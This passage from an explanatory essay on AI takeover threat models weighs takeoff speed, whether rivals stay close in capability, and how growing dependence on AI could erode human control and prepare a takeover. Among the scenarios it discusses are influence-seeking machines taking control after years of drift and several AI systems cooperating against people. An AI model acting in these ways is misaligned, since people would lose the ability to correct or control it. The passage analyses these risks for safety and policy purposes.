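Even a loop that passed the test might weaken quickly if AI could improve only some of the algorithms used in training. The algorithms it couldn't improve would soon limit progress, just as the steps that faster thinking can't speed up do. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt".

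Better algorithms may also need more chips. In an extreme version of this idea, a system's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of its training compute and its algorithm quality. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. The company would have to wait for more chips, which software alone can't produce.

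Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration is more likely to come first in "narrow" abilities, such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A company might then be centuries ahead in some fields but barely ahead in running a factory or winning an election. This would probably delay a takeover, though perhaps not by much if the narrow abilities included hacking.

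Forecasters disagree about this partly because they are predicting different events. In August 2025 the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster, a forecaster with an excellent record, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Clark and the METR forecasters could both be right, because AI could do all the research and still make slow progress if ideas kept getting harder to find.

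Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes a middle position. It forecasts that AI will make research engineering at the leading companies perhaps twice as fast by early 2027, but that Anthropic's prediction of AGI by then will be wrong.

### Whether competitors would stay close

Critch's production web depends on competitors of similar strength. A faster takeoff could end that parity, because even a small delay could leave one competitor far less capable than the others.

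According to AI Futures Project, the leading score on the Epoch index rises by about 15 points a year, and the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the leaders. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), an earlier version of the same forecast, put the lag at four months but noted that the index arguably understates the gap. The table shows how many points the followers would trail by if progress became ten times faster.

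| Pace of the leaders | When followers reach the same level | Gap with a 4-month lag today | Gap with a 7-month lag today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 4 or 7 months later, as now | 5 points | 9 points |
| 150 points a year | Still 4 or 7 months later | 50 points | 88 points |
| 150 points a year | 12 or 21 days later | 5 points | 9 points |

A gap of 50 points is about three times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. In the middle row, the followers still reach every level four months after the leader, as they do today, but by then the leader makes more progress in four months than it would have made in three years at the old pace. If the followers speed up as much as the leader does, the lag shrinks to 12 days and the gap stays at 5 points.

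The result depends on whether followers can get whatever makes the leader faster. If a company releases its best models as soon as they are ready, rivals can use them for their own research. But a company that expects its lead to grow has a reason to keep its best model to itself. If better algorithms are useless without more chips, a leader with few chips can't pull far ahead of a follower with many, but a leader that also has the most chips might.

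Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small technical advantage could turn into a large difference in power. But Kokotajlo doesn't expect any company to get as far ahead as the leader does in AI 2027, his group's earlier scenario.

Competition between AI developers is also different from competition between the firms that use AI. A thousand manufacturers could compete for customers while all renting the same AI system from one developer. The production web could form among them even if that developer had no serious rival. But the developer could then cut off any of them or change what their systems did, which would give it an opportunity to take control of the whole network.

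### Too many contenders for one winner

Many people expect AI to spread too widely for any single actor to win. Alexander describes two long-standing schools of thought. One, which he associates with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expects AI's rise to be gradual and multipolar. The other, which he links to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a sudden rise with a single dominant system. The second school often cites human evolution, in which a fairly small change from earlier apes seems to have led to an enormous jump in ability.

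One commenter in a debate about sudden takeoffs imagined genetically enhanced people who get a little smarter with every generation. They would gradually win more of the top jobs and own more of the wealth, and might eventually be able to take over by force. But no single "superhuman" would exist whose creation decided everything. The commenter expected AI to gain influence in the same way, which would give people a chance to learn from failures and correct later systems.

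That is an argument against a sudden takeover, but it describes something close to gradual disempowerment. The commenter's optimism depends on people continuing to correct the systems as the systems gain influence, but in the structural stories people lose that ability. A takeover is also still possible with many contenders, because several AI systems could cooperate against people, or one actor could win after years of close competition.

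### How erosion could prepare a takeover

Structural failure may contribute to a takeover rather than be an alternative to it. It would leave officials and soldiers less able to refuse orders, so a takeover would require less superiority.

Suppose an actor needs a 50-point lead on the capabilities index to override everybody else, and the leader is 5 points ahead and gaining 5 more each year. A takeover becomes possible after nine years. If growing dependence on AI also lowers the required lead by 10 points a year, a takeover becomes possible after three years, when the lead and the requirement are both 20 points. The leader's technology improves at the same speed in both cases. Nobody knows how large a lead a takeover would need, or whether the index is a good way to measure it.

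Dependence can also make people less willing to act while they still can. A few years ago, a ban on developing more powerful AI would have had little effect on the stock market. Now that a large part of its value depends on investment in AI, opponents of a ban cite the damage it would do to the market. Their argument will be stronger in five years if investment keeps growing.

A rapid takeoff could also cause erosion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that fast technological change might temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions before the rules adapted. Shulman argues that partial control of AI is unstable, which suggests that structural drift would often end in a takeover unless people reversed it first.

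In Christiano's story, slow drift comes first and influence-seeking machines then take control, so a record of only the final takeover would leave out the years of drift that made it possible. If most takeovers happened this way, how early the drift began would matter more than which failure came first. But a takeover that followed a sufficiently sudden takeoff wouldn't need this preparation, because a system that could defeat every army and police force wouldn't need people to hand over control of them first.

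The two dangers can call for different policies. A pause in training more powerful systems delays a takeover, but it also gives a structural failure more time to unfold, because companies can keep adopting the AI they already have. The extra time helps only if people also use it to keep control of what they have handed over to AI. In America, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition could slow both dangers, since developers need data centres to train new models and businesses need them to run existing ones.
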